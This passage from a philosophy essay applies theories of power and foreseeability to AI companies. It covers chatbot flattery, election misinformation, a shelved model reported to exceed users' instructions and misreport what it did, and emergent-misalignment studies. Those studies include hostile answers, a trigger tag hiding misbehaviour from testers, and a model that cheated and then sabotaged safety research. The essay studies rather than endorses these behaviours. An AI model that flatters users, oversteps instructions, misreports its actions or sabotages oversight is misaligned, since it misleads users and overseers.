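Some of Abizadeh's own cases are also hard to fit to the strict reading. He includes a high-ranking civil servant who cares only about following the correct procedure, and the tyrant cares only about obeying his adviser. Neither obviously wants to be the one who affects people's lives. Abizadeh says the tyrant favours his own efficacy, but he stipulates this, and nothing else in the story requires it. So he seems to need the relaxed reading to include the tyrant and the civil servant, and the strict one to exclude the commuter.

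This is a serious problem for applying the account to AI companies. On the relaxed reading, nearly every side effect that a company knows about and tolerates is an exercise of its power. On the strict reading, the answer depends on how ambitious its executives are. If a company's founders hope to transform society, it exercises power through effects that would be mere side effects if a more modest company sold the same chatbot. Users have little reason to care about that difference. Both councillors controlled the decision and knew about the noise, and those facts seem to be what matters, whatever each of them favoured.

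### Power or luck

Abizadeh is also answering an older argument that people often get what they want by luck rather than power. Brian Barry distinguished those who do well by exercising power from "the passive beneficiaries of the activities of others". *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) sets out Barry's definitions. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much that probability rises if you try. If a company has a 60 percent chance of a favourable law without lobbying and a 75 percent chance with it, its luck is 60 percent and its decisiveness is 15 percentage points. Its power depends on how much opposition it could overcome. If Mexico's interests happen to coincide with the United States' more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that doesn't make it more powerful.

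An unplanned rise in the use of ChatGPT looks like luck by this definition, since OpenAI got something it wanted without trying to get it. But Barry also explains luck as what would have happened without the person's intervention, and this rise would not have happened without the updates. The two descriptions usually fit the same cases, but only the first fits by-products, which are benefits an agent's action produces while she is trying to do something else. If a rival's chatbot had broken down for a week and its users had moved to ChatGPT, OpenAI would have been lucky on both descriptions.

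The political scientist Keith Dowding took Barry's idea further. He thinks that some groups are systematically lucky, meaning that society is structured so that they regularly get what they want without having to act. In an interview with New Philosopher, he said he came to this idea partly through the case of British farmers. After the Second World War, they made up about 2 percent of voters and were not concentrated in marginal constituencies, yet governments of both parties often did what they wanted. One explanation was that farming was strategically important, so the government already wanted much the same things as the farmers.

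One can make a similar argument about AI companies. People like praise, and no AI company made them that way. Any company that trains a chatbot on its users' approval will tend to produce one that flatters them, and some users will return more often as a result. On Dowding's view, the company could be systematically lucky to get the extra visits, without having exercised any power to bring them about. He could still hold that a company like OpenAI has power, because he identifies agents' power by their resources and OpenAI has many.

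Abizadeh asks whether the benefit would change if the agent's preferences did. Someone who gets clean water from an old and reliable waterworks merely benefits from it, because it would go on supplying water even if she came to prefer kombucha. OpenAI, by contrast, had ways to reduce both the flattery and the use. After a study with MIT found that the heaviest users fared worst, safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not act on the idea for months, partly because some colleagues thought the study too small. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating. Some users found it cold, and that autumn the company let them choose a friendlier personality. OpenAI could not get all the use it wanted, as the Code Orange shows, but the way its chatbot treated people did follow its decisions,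 which is hard to describe as luck.

Lukes and Haglund object to the idea of systematic luck. They argue that attributing an outcome to luck is a way of declining to explain it. When what happens regularly suits a group's interests, something must be sustaining the pattern, and they want to know what it is. They also think that the word "luck" treats inequality as if it were not a political matter. Capitalists have less power in countries with a social democratic history, such as those in Scandinavia, because of political choices. Similarly, although nobody chose that people should like praise, OpenAI's staff chose to train a model on data from the thumbs-up button.

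Dowding replies that luck depends on the size of the gain as well as the odds. Most people would say that someone who wins a million dollars at odds of a thousand to one is luckier than someone who wins a thousand dollars at ten million to one. His better point is that if an advantage arises without anyone acting to preserve it, ending it takes a different kind of intervention. If every chatbot trained on approval drifts towards flattery, for instance, replacing the managers of one company would achieve very little, and a rule about training might achieve more. This is a good reason to find out how an advantage arises, but it does not show that those who enjoy it have no power. Barry himself did not go as far as Dowding. In *Capitalists Rule. OK?*, Barry (2003) argued that people could deny that capitalists collectively have power over governments only by placing "ad hoc and arbitrary" limits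 on the concept of power.

Lukes and Haglund also reject the assumption, which Barry and Dowding share with Abizadeh, that power serves what the powerful want. They count the status or money that a person's position brings her as a result of her power, even if she never sought it and came to value it only once she had it. So if OpenAI's managers began to care about the extra use only after they saw the figures, the growth would fail Abizadeh's linkage test but could still be a product of the company's power. Lukes and Haglund prefer to speak of interests, which people can have without knowing it. They keep a loose connection between power and advantage, since it would be odd to call someone powerful if she always lost. But they don't require her to welcome each effect, or even to know about it. Their example is an investor whose decision puts people she has never heard of out of work.

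## Lukes: unintended effects count if they could have been foreseen

In Lukes's view, the investor who puts strangers out of work can exercise power over them without knowing what she has done, but only if she could have found out. *Power* (Lukes 2005) reprints the short 1974 essay in which he first set this limit, along with two newer chapters that revise much else. His account avoids the problem of the two councillors because it does not depend on what an agent favours, so if one of them exercised power over the villagers, the other did too.

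### Not knowing what one is doing

In 1974 Lukes held that one party exercises power over another when it affects the other in a way that goes against the other's interests. He conceded that the phrase "exercising power" normally suggests an individual acting on purpose. Partly because English has no better word, he still used it for people, groups and institutions, whether or not they are conscious of exercising power.

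Lukes then had to explain how someone could exercise power without being aware of it. An agent may not know her real motive, like a manager who thinks she is criticising a junior for his own good when she is really jealous of him. She may not know how others understand her, like a professor whose idle remark about a book sends twenty students to the library. Or she may not know the consequences of what she does. Lukes thought only ignorance of consequences was a special problem for a theory of power. It is also the kind of ignorance that matters when an AI system does something its controllers did not expect.

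Lukes's solution was to ask whether the agent could have found out what she did not know. Suppose a drug company sells a dangerous drug, and its scientists and managers don't know of the danger. They could have taken steps to find out, so their ignorance does not refute the charge that the company exercised a power of life and death over the public. Cigarette companies, by contrast, did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking might be harmful. Where the knowledge was not available, Lukes wrote, talk of an exercise of power "appears to lose all its point".

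In the cigarette example, it is hard to say when a company's ignorance became remediable. King James I called smoking "dangerous to the lungs" in 1604, long before there were any cigarette companies. Strong evidence about lung cancer came only around 1950, when researchers such as Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared hospital patients with and without the disease. But much of their method was asking people how much they smoked, and a rich company could have paid someone to do that decades earlier. A cigarette company's ignorance in 1935 was therefore remediable if we ask only whether a study was possible, but perhaps not if somebody must also have had good reason to think of one. Lukes saw this difficulty and said that the test requires historical judgments about what people in a given culture were in a position to discover.

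Lukes also switches between two standards without saying so. He introduces the hard cases as ones in which nobody could expect the agent to know the consequences, then asks whether the agent could have found out. A company can find out many things that nobody would expect it to, for instance by trying a drug on ten thousand people for thirty years. If an effect is foreseeable whenever the company could possibly have discovered it, almost every effect is foreseeable. If the test is instead what we can reasonably expect a company to foresee, we need a standard of care before we can apply it, and an unforeseen effect is an exercise of power only where the company was careless not to foresee it. The second reading is more useful and is probably the one Lukes intended. But those who require intention already held that the right complaint in such cases was negligence, and they may feel that Lukes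 has conceded their point.

On either reading, OpenAI's ignorance of the flattery in April looks like the drug company's ignorance, because OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk but did not test for it.

Power must require more than foreseeability. The train passenger with flu might have guessed from his cough that he was infectious, and he harmed a dozen people, but it would be odd to say that he exercised power over them. Lukes's 1974 definition does not clearly exclude him. His later one probably does, because under it, having power over people means being able to constrain their choices and so secure their compliance. The later definition also makes the flattery a harder case, since a user whom a chatbot has made more confident in her ideas is not obviously complying with anyone.

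### Effective without being successful

Lukes distinguishes effective exercises of power from successful ones. An exercise is effective when it gets someone to do, think or feel what she otherwise would not. It is successful when the change is also the one the agent wanted, and Lukes reserves the word "control" for successful exercises. His distinction allows people to exercise power in ways that go against their own wishes, whereas on the obvious Weberian account every exercise of power is successful. In Lukes's terms, the April flattery was effective but unsuccessful, since it changed people in ways that OpenAI had not wanted.

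Lukes adds a category for effects with more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a woman asks two chatbots whether she should resign, both tell her at the same moment that it is a brave idea, and either answer alone would have persuaded her. Neither company made a difference to the result, because the other's chatbot would have persuaded her anyway. Lukes would say each company still exercised power, in what he calls the operative sense, so neither can use the other's influence as an excuse.

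To show that an exercise of power was effective, we have to know what people would otherwise have done. This is easy in an open conflict, because we can see what the losing side wanted. Without one, we need another comparison. Lukes's model is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in two neighbouring cities in Indiana. They were equally polluted and had similar populations, but East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949 and Gary waited until 1962. Gary depended on a single company, US Steel, whose executives would agree sympathetically that pollution was terrible but take no position. Crenson concluded that the company's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue out of local politics for years. East Chicago gave him some idea of what the people of Gary would have done if US Steel had not had that reputation.

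An AI company can make a much better comparison than Crenson could. In an A/B test, the users who keep the old model show what the users of the new one would have been like without it. OpenAI's test before the April release did not look at how the answers affected people. If a company could have measured an effect by adding a question to a test it was already running, it will find it hard to argue that it had no way of knowing about that effect.

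Under the 1974 definition, an effect must also be contrary to people's interests. Many users liked the new version, but it could still have been against their interests, which for Lukes depend on what they would choose if they could decide with some independence from the party whose power is in question. The owner of a failed soggy cereal cafe may have enjoyed the praise and still have had an interest in hearing the truth. Harmless changes, such as a new style of writing emails, would count as "influence" under Lukes's 1974 definition, as they would for Wrong. By 2005 Lukes preferred to define power as the ability to bring about significant effects, in particular by furthering one's own interests or affecting other people's, for better or worse. Under this wider definition, a company could have power through unintended effects that do people good.

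The commander whose soldiers refuse his order is an awkward case for the category of effective but unsuccessful power. He might well have foreseen the refusal, and if the soldiers go to military prison, he has damaged their interests too. Lukes's 1974 definitions therefore seem to imply that he exercised power over them effectively, which is as hard to accept as it was under Dahl's formula.

### What changed in 2005

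The newer chapters contain a partial answer to the case of the commander. By then Lukes had come to treat power as a capacity, but he still counted unintended effects. A pollster may influence an election she only meant to measure, and a firm that raises its prices or makes an investment may open or close opportunities for people unknown to it. He wrote that such consequences can be unforeseen, "though to count as power they must be foreseeable". But he now added that effects that frustrate an agent's intentions may show a lack of power to control events. The soldiers' refusal is plausibly an effect of this kind.

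Unintended effects can also make an agent more powerful. Lukes imagines someone who can get her way on one issue, in present circumstances, by taking action. Other things being equal, she has more power if she can prevail on several issues, if she could do so in other circumstances too, if she doesn't have to act, or if her power has significant effects beyond those she intends.

Unintended effects therefore seem to count both for and against an agent's power. This is consistent if they are evidence about different abilities. Suppose a central bank raises interest rates to slow inflation, and half the builders in a town go bankrupt. The bankruptcies show how badly the bank can hurt builders, and also that it could not slow inflation while sparing them. The April release was likewise evidence of both OpenAI's reach and its imperfect control.

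Affecting many people without controlling the effects is still a poor sort of power. An army whose shells fall at random across a county will hurt more people than one that hits its targets, but no general would prefer it. This is why Lukes's phrase "other things being equal" is important. Unintended effects add to the power of an agent who can already get what she wants, but it is much less clear that they add anything when they replace what she wanted.

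Lukes counts power as domination only if it also works against the interests of those subject to it and furthers, or at least does not harm, the interests of the powerful. Suppose that the flattery harmed users and eventually cost OpenAI more in lawsuits than it gained from increased use. Taken literally, the condition implies that users were not dominated, but would have been if the company had gained overall. It is strange for domination to depend on the company's accounts. Lukes may have meant only that the relationship as a whole must suit the powerful, which is more plausible and closer to what he and Haglund wrote about power and advantage.

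The test of remediable ignorance is still in the third edition, which includes the original text and the 2005 additions along with two new chapters, according to the literary agency Georgina Capel (2021). Circus Bazaar published a preface that Lukes wrote in 2025 for a further reissue. In it, he again says that power can exist without anyone deliberately exercising it. He attributes power to individual or collective human agents, not to "machines or algorithms". He deliberately says little about what AI means for the theory of power, except that it empowers people with the expertise to use it over people without that expertise.

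### The argument from responsibility

It is not obvious why a capacity should stop at what its owner can know. Lukes himself allows that people have some powers irrespective of their wills, such as the power to understand a language they know when somebody speaks it near them. He needs a separate reason for the foreseeability condition, and he finds it in responsibility. One can set out his argument like this:

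1. To say that an agent exercised power in bringing about an effect is to hold it at least partly responsible for that effect.
2. An agent is responsible for an effect only if it could have acted differently and, where it did not know of the effect, could have found out.
3. So an agent does not exercise power in bringing about an effect that it could not have found out about.

The argument is valid, and others besides Lukes have accepted its first premise. Lukes quotes Terence Ball, who wrote that when we call someone powerful we are "assigning responsibility to a human agent or agency" for outcomes that affect other people's interests. The American sociologist C. Wright Mills had similarly distinguished power from fate. He attributed events to fate when no identifiable group was both powerful enough to decide them and in a position to foresee the consequences.

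But suppose a king delirious with fever orders three executions, and his guards obey him, as they always do. The king is not to blame, because he did not know what he was saying and could not have known. It is still natural to say that he exercised power over the three people who died, so the example counts against the first premise if "responsible" means "to blame".

Lukes can reply that blame is only one sort of responsibility. Hayward and Lukes distinguish moral, political, legal and historical responsibility, and the courtiers might reasonably hold the king politically responsible by appointing a regent. This makes the first premise easier to believe but undermines the second. In the same dialogue, Lukes says that we can hold officials responsible for solving problems they did nothing to cause, simply because of their office. If political responsibility doesn't require having caused the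 problem, it can hardly require having been able to foresee it. The argument needs both premises to hold for the same sort of responsibility, but the first is plausible for political responsibility and the second for moral responsibility.

The second premise also has problems. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for something he could not have avoided. He imagined a man who decides to do something while a bystander waits, ready to make him do it if he shows any sign of deciding otherwise. The bystander never has to interfere, so the man seems fully responsible. Storrs-Fox (2025) argues that even if examples like Frankfurt's fail, we have only weak reasons to think that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. This would weaken Lukes's general theory, which ties power closely to that ability. It matters less for undiscoverable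 effects, because the knowledge requirement excludes the early cigarette companies, and Frankfurt's example does not challenge that requirement, since the man knows what he is doing.

The knowledge requirement is more secure, at least for blame, but people do not always apply it. The 1985 European directive on defective products excused producers from liability if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, but let member states remove that defence. Both choices seem coherent. Van de Poel and Sand point out that with some new technologies, including AI, we may be unable to learn of a risk until the harm has happened, and they leave open how far anyone can be responsible for such risks.

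Botting (2015), in *Inabilities, Excuses and Exemptions*, argues that inability is not in general an excuse, because taking part in the actions of certain collectives gives people responsibilities. This argument might apply to an engineer who could not personally have discovered what a model would do, but it does not obviously apply when nobody could have discovered it.

### Whether the account is circular

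Peter Morriss accepts that power and responsibility are connected, but he thinks the connection is "essentially negative", a phrase Lukes quotes. People can clear themselves of responsibility by showing that they lacked power, but having power is not enough to make them responsible. A man accused of burgling a house in Leeds can clear himself by proving that he was in Cardiff, since he then had no power to do it. Proving that he was in Leeds with a crowbar would not convict him, because plenty of people in Leeds could have burgled the house and did not. To decide who is morally responsible, we look at what people did or failed to do.

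This seems right, and it suggests that Lukes's account may be circular. If we need to know what OpenAI had the power to do before we can hold it responsible for the flattery, we can't also need to know whether it was responsible before we can say that it had the power. Lukes's wording also sounds circular. In 1974 he explained that to speak of an exercise of power is to assume that it is in the agent's "power to act differently", which uses the word he was explaining. In the dialogue with Hayward he calls people who could help to remedy an injustice they did not cause "responsible and thus powerful", although they seem to be responsible because they are able to help.

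Lukes replies that Morriss does not go far enough. Any large outcome has many causes, and when we say who has power, we pick out the few agents behind it whom we can hold responsible. Following Mills, Lukes has in mind especially people in strategic positions who could make changes that would benefit large parts of society but do not. They may never have done anything a court would act on, so a theory of power limited to culprits would leave them out.

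This describes well how people argue about power in politics. But it explains why some powerful agents interest us more than others, and an agent can be powerful without interesting us at all. Lukes could avoid the circularity by treating ability as basic. An agent's ability to do certain things helps to make it responsible for some of the results, and we call those results exercises of its power. Responsibility would then help to define the exercise of power but not power itself. With this change, however, foreseeability would limit only which effects we count as uses of an agent's power, not how much power it has, and in 2005 Lukes applied it to power in general.

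Lukes is unlikely to be embarrassed that the foreseeability test involves moral judgments. He and Haglund hold that every conception of power reflects a particular moral and political viewpoint, even those offered as purely analytic. But Morriss (2006), in *Steven Lukes on the Concept of Power*, argues that Lukes undermined his own case when he admitted that his 1974 concept was flawed, and that he could save it by recognising that he is "not, in fact, using a concept of power at all". Similarly, foreseeability may be a good test of whether an agent should answer for an effect but a poor test of whether the effect came from the agent's power.

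### Effects that nobody could have discovered

Suppose two companies sell the same drug to the same number of people, twenty years apart, and the same number die. When the first company sells the drug, no test exists that would reveal the danger. By the time the second does, a laboratory in another country has invented one, but the company does not bother to use it. According to Lukes, only the second company exercised a power of life and death over its customers. Yet both companies decided what went into people's bodies, and both could have kept the drug off the market. The only difference is an invention that neither company had any part in. That invention may affect what we should think of a company for what it does to its customers, but it is hard to see how it could change what the company does to them.

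Dowding's *Three‐Dimensional Power* (2006) suggests a simpler way to treat such cases. He distinguishes people who knowingly dominate others from people who do so without realising it, and judges them differently. We could likewise say that both drug companies exercised the same power, but blame only the second.

Without any limit on which effects count, the concept of power would arguably cover far too much. A woman who opens a café may be the reason two of her customers meet, marry and have a daughter who later bankrupts a bank. If undiscoverable effects count, we need another reason to deny that the café owner exercised power over the bank's depositors. The length of the causal chain and the free choices of everyone along it may be reason enough, but neither would exclude the first drug company, whose product killed people directly.

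A better defence of Lukes's limit is based on control. A man in front of a locked safe can physically turn the dial to any number, but if he doesn't know the combination and can't learn it, there is an obvious sense in which he can't open the safe. The first drug company was in much the same position. It could choose whether to sell the drug, but it couldn't choose between selling a safe drug and selling a lethal one, because nobody could tell them apart. This defence preserves something of Weber's idea that power is getting one's way, without requiring the agent to intend each effect, and it doesn't rely on blame.

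An agent that could not have foreseen an effect may still have produced it, just as a man who spins a safe's dial at random and happens to open it has still opened it. The agent may also know that it is taking a gamble. A company that releases a new kind of system to hundreds of millions of people in one day, when it could have started with a few thousand and watched what happened to them, is partly responsible for its own ignorance. Lukes does not say how far back to look for a time when the agent could have found out. If we look only at the day of the release, a company benefits from not finding out, as it does when power requires intention. If we look back over the years in which the company might have built the means to find out, much of the harm that seemed undiscoverable was foreseeable.

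## Whether AI developers could have foreseen the effect

Whether an AI company could have foreseen an effect of its system depends on who was supposed to find out, how much time and money that would have taken, and by when they needed to know. It depends even more on how specifically we describe the effect. For example, anyone at the company can predict that its chatbot will give some wrong answers next Tuesday, even though they can't predict the exact words it will use with a particular person.

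### How to describe the effect

Courts were deciding whether harm was foreseeable long before AI. In 1958 Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords decided for the boy in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) because anyone could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody would have expected the explosion.

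It is less obvious what counts as a "kind" when the product is a chatbot. Whether the company could have foreseen an effect depends on how specifically we describe it. The company could always have foreseen that its model would harm somebody somehow, since every popular model will, but no engineer could have known that it would tell a certain woman in Tucson that she had until Friday to register to vote.

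A sensible rule is to use a description of the effect that is specific enough for the company to act on. A company that knows its chatbot gives out-of-date registration deadlines can fetch current ones, add a link to the state's website or have the chatbot decline the question. If it knows only that something will go wrong, it has no particular fault to fix, although it can still release the system slowly. This rule fits the best defence of Lukes's limit, which was that an agent can't choose between outcomes it can't tell apart, because a company that knows enough to take a precaution can choose between them.

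Whether an effect is foreseeable also depends on the agent. A developer with hundreds of researchers can discover things about its model that a dentist who puts the same model on her website cannot, and it may have already discovered some of them without publishing them. The developer may therefore be able to foresee a bad answer that the dentist could not. This is compatible with Lukes's view, because we assess each agent's power separately.

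### What ten thousand clean tests show

Companies look for faults mainly by testing, and some simple arithmetic shows how much a test can reveal. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that a company runs 10,000 test conversations, looking for one particular fault, and never sees it. If the fault really occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of getting 10,000 clean ones is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 in 10,000, so statisticians call that figure the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. (For a clean test of any size, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests.)

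Three in 10,000 sounds low. But if people have 100 million conversations a day with the chatbot, it allows up to 30,000 failures daily. Rarer faults are even easier to miss:

| True failure rate | Chance that all 10,000 tests are clean | Failures per day in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 100,000 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 10,000 |
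| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 100 |

A fault that occurs once in a million conversations would escape the test 99 times out of 100 and still affect about 100 people a day. Nobody could predict which people it would affect, or when, but at least one failure a day would be almost certain.

The arithmetic shows that a test that finds no fault is weak evidence against a rare one, though it does not show that any such fault exists. If a company already has reason to expect the fault, perhaps because a rival's model had it, 10,000 conversations without the fault give the company little reason to stop expecting it.

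It also assumes, optimistically, that the tests resemble real conversations and that somebody notices every failure. Testers tend to ask short, tidy questions, whereas a lonely user may talk to a chatbot for six hours. Some faults can't be seen in a single answer. For example, a model that praises people slightly too much may never give an answer that a tester would mark as wrong.

Testers don't have to choose conversations at random. Suppose a fault occurs in one in a million conversations overall, but mostly when users believe they have made a secret scientific discovery, and it shows up in one in a hundred of those conversations. Then 300 tests of that situation would have a 95 percent chance of finding it. But someone has to think of testing that situation, and anyone who does has already partly foreseen the fault.

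Without that idea, the company would need about three million random tests to have the same chance. A large developer can afford the computing. At one minute per conversation, reading the results would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, but a company with billions in revenue could hire 25 people for a year. Alternatively, it could give the new version to 1 percent of its users, who would have a million conversations a day, and expect the fault to appear within about three days. The company would then be testing the model on the public, though on far fewer people than a full release would reach.

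What "could have found out" means depends on how much effort we expect from the developer. It seems reasonable to expect more from a company that will expose more people to its system, because each of them bears a risk and a test costs the same however many users there are.

### Wrong answers about voting

Developers can foresee some faults without a clever test, because people have been complaining about them for years. In February 2024, Fortune reported on a trial in which election officials and AI researchers found chatbots prone to sending voters to polling places that do not exist. OpenAI had promised in January to direct people with such questions to CanIVote.org, an official-information site. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a test in which none of GPT-4's answers mentioned the site, and one wrongly implied that people with felony convictions in Nevada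 had to go through a process to regain their voting rights.

Developers were also finding such errors themselves. Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes how the company had outside experts ask its chatbot, Claude, questions such as which forms of identification Ohio accepts. An earlier version of Claude sometimes gave wrong or outdated answers about registration because it had no access to the internet. Anthropic identified about ten remedies, including rewarding the model in training for sending people to authoritative sources.

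More than two years later, the fault was still common. In June 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models on ordinary voters' questions about ten US states. Of the English answers, 12 percent were outdated or wrong, and another 16 percent left out something a voter might need. Meta's chatbot twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was accurate and complete 89 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 64 percent. Some of the states had rules that had recently changed or were in dispute, so these rates are probably worse than the national average.

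The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026) reports similar results from October in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In its sample, 13.9 percent of answers about the mechanics of voting were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have misled someone into a mistake such as missing a deadline. About one in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

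Such tests may not show exactly what a voter would see. De la Fuente and colleagues put their questions to five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack election safeguards that the companies add to their consumer products. They also asked each question only once, and a model can answer the same question differently the next time.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports no errors in 402 answers early in 2026, down from error rates of 6.9 percent for Google's AI and 8.2 percent for ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025. By the same arithmetic as before, 402 answers without an error are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7 percent. At least 79 of the answers were also bare lists of links, which contained little that could be wrong. States United cautions that the result may not hold beyond the questions and the three states it tested.

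Even a small share of conversations could produce a steady number of mistakes. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, or 5,100 in every million. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of those people asked how or when to vote, and that Claude got a third of the answers wrong. There would be 170 wrong answers per million conversations. Anthropic could have estimated that number in advance without knowing who would receive the wrong answers.

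Under the rule that the description should make clear what the company should do, these errors were plainly foreseeable, and the companies acted on them. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner that sends American voters to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service, and a test of whether Claude searches the web when someone asks about the midterms. Two of its models did so 92 and 95 percent of the time. But a model can search the web and still get the deadline wrong. Sonnet 4.6 scored only 64 percent when de la Fuente and colleagues tested it with web search switched on.

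OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that by 20 October ChatGPT was getting registration rules and polling places from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with election officials. By then, early voting had begun in several states. Using the same source earlier would have helped voters in the primaries, so a critic could fairly say the remedy came late.

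A company that passes Lukes's test in this way has not necessarily exercised power over anybody. The publisher of a telephone directory knows that some of the numbers will be wrong, but it would be odd to say that the publisher exercises power over the people who dial them. Those callers can usually tell at once that they have the wrong number, however, whereas a voter who trusts a false deadline from a chatbot may find out only when it is too late. If enough people rely on one chatbot for such facts, its controllers can determine who turns up to vote, even if they don't want to. If they could have foreseen this effect, they can't attribute it to bad luck.

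### A model that failed its tests

Developers sometimes find a fault in testing before the public does. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but dropped the plan after its researchers raised concerns. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the model could exceed a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done. According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

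OpenAI did not release the model, so its behaviour had no effect on the public to classify. But suppose that OpenAI had released it, and that a month later the model had deleted a customer's files without permission and reported that all was well. OpenAI could not have predicted the loss of those particular files, but it would have known that the model did this kind of thing, and releasing it anyway would have exposed every customer to that risk. On Lukes's view, the loss would easily have met the condition of foreseeability.

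The case also shows why it is better to ask what a company could have foreseen than what it did foresee. If only the effects a company foresaw counted as exercises of power, a company that tested its model carefully would exercise more power than a careless rival with an identical model. Lukes's criterion treats the two companies alike if ordinary testing would have found the fault.

What counts as an ordinary test changes as companies learn to do more. After September 2026, another leading developer whose model exceeded its instructions and misreported its actions could hardly say that no one knew how to look for such behaviour. A firm with six employees might still say so, particularly if it can't afford the computing power the test needs. But it can usually find out that a larger firm has had the problem, and it can choose not to give its model access to customers' files.

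### A surprise in the laboratory

The best candidate for an AI effect that nobody foresaw comes from an experiment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) models that had already had safety training. In each of about 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning the danger. None of the examples dealt with politics, violence or the place of AI in the world.

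The researchers then asked the models open questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of eight questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 percent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programmers. The effect did not appear when the researchers used secure code. It also did not appear when the user in the examples wanted insecure code for teaching, so insecure code alone was evidently not enough to produce it.

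Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans. The survey was informal, but it is much better evidence than asking people afterwards, when almost any result starts to seem obvious. But the researchers only had to judge results that someone else had thought of, which is easier than foreseeing them.

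Whether the effect was foreseeable depends on how it is described. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* groups it with earlier findings about the limits of safety training, including work by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the person doing it means no harm. A developer who knew this work could have foreseen that fine-tuning on code might make a model easier to misuse.

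The models in the new experiment, however, still often refused harmful requests, and they also produced malicious responses that no one had asked for. A company worried about the older problem, obedience to harmful requests, would have checked whether its model still refused to explain how to make a bomb. That check might well have missed the new fault. Under the rule about precautions, then, the older research did not make the new effect foreseeable.

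Anyone able to fine-tune GPT-4o could have run the experiment cheaply in 2024, so developers could have remedied their ignorance, if all that requires is that a study was possible. But they had little reason to choose this experiment over thousands of others that were just as cheap. A company that had fine-tuned a programming assistant on sloppy code that year, and then found it insulting customers, would have had about as good an excuse as anyone can have in this field.

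The company would have had no excuse for ignoring the customers' first complaints. Nor could it have said that it had no warning of surprises in general, because AI developers often say that they cannot anticipate everything their models will do. That warning is too vague to show which fault to look for, but it is a reason to try a new version on a few people before giving it to everyone.

### After the first report

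After Betley and colleagues published their findings in February 2025, it became harder for developers to claim that they could not have foreseen the effect. In June, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial tips or dangerous sports advice could produce the same effect, in up to 40 percent of answers and in some very small models. OpenAI's researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that accompanied the hostile answers and might serve as a warning sign. They also found that training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the effect.

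In November 2025 Anthropic's researchers found something similar in conditions closer to ordinary training. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's real training. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage a piece of safety research in about 12 percent of trials. By then, a developer had a specific reason to check for broad misbehaviour after narrow training, a rough idea of how often to expect it, and some ways to correct it.

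If a company's fine-tuned model turned on its customers in 2026, its behaviour might be identical to that of a model in 2024. Under Lukes's test, only the 2026 case could be an exercise of power, because of papers that other people had written in between. The example of the two drug companies has the same awkward result, but here the change takes only about a year. A defender of the test can reply that, because of the papers, the company could choose between a fine-tuned model with this fault and one without it, which it could not do in 2024.

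Researchers post more papers on AI than anyone can read, and a small deployer, such as a dentist with a chatbot on her website, reads none of them. It seems fair to expect a large developer to know of a much-discussed result within weeks. It may be fair to expect a small deployer to know of it only once the developer has warned its customers, which gives developers a reason to warn them promptly.

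A company may know that a kind of fault exists, test for it in good faith and still miss it. In one version of their experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain tag. The model hardly ever gave hostile answers unless the tag was there. A tester who did not know about the tag would probably have passed the model as safe. Whether such a fault was foreseeable depends on whether the company could have learned about the tag, for instance by examining its training data.

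A company's own discoveries about its model matter more than anything it reads. Suppose a company releases a model in January, learns in March that it sometimes gives dangerous advice about medicines, and keeps it in service until a replacement is ready in May. The unchanged model may give identical advice in February and April, but by April the company knows about the fault and could withdraw the model, whereas in February it did not know and perhaps could not have known. If the company exercises power through the model's advice at all, the case for saying so is far stronger in April.

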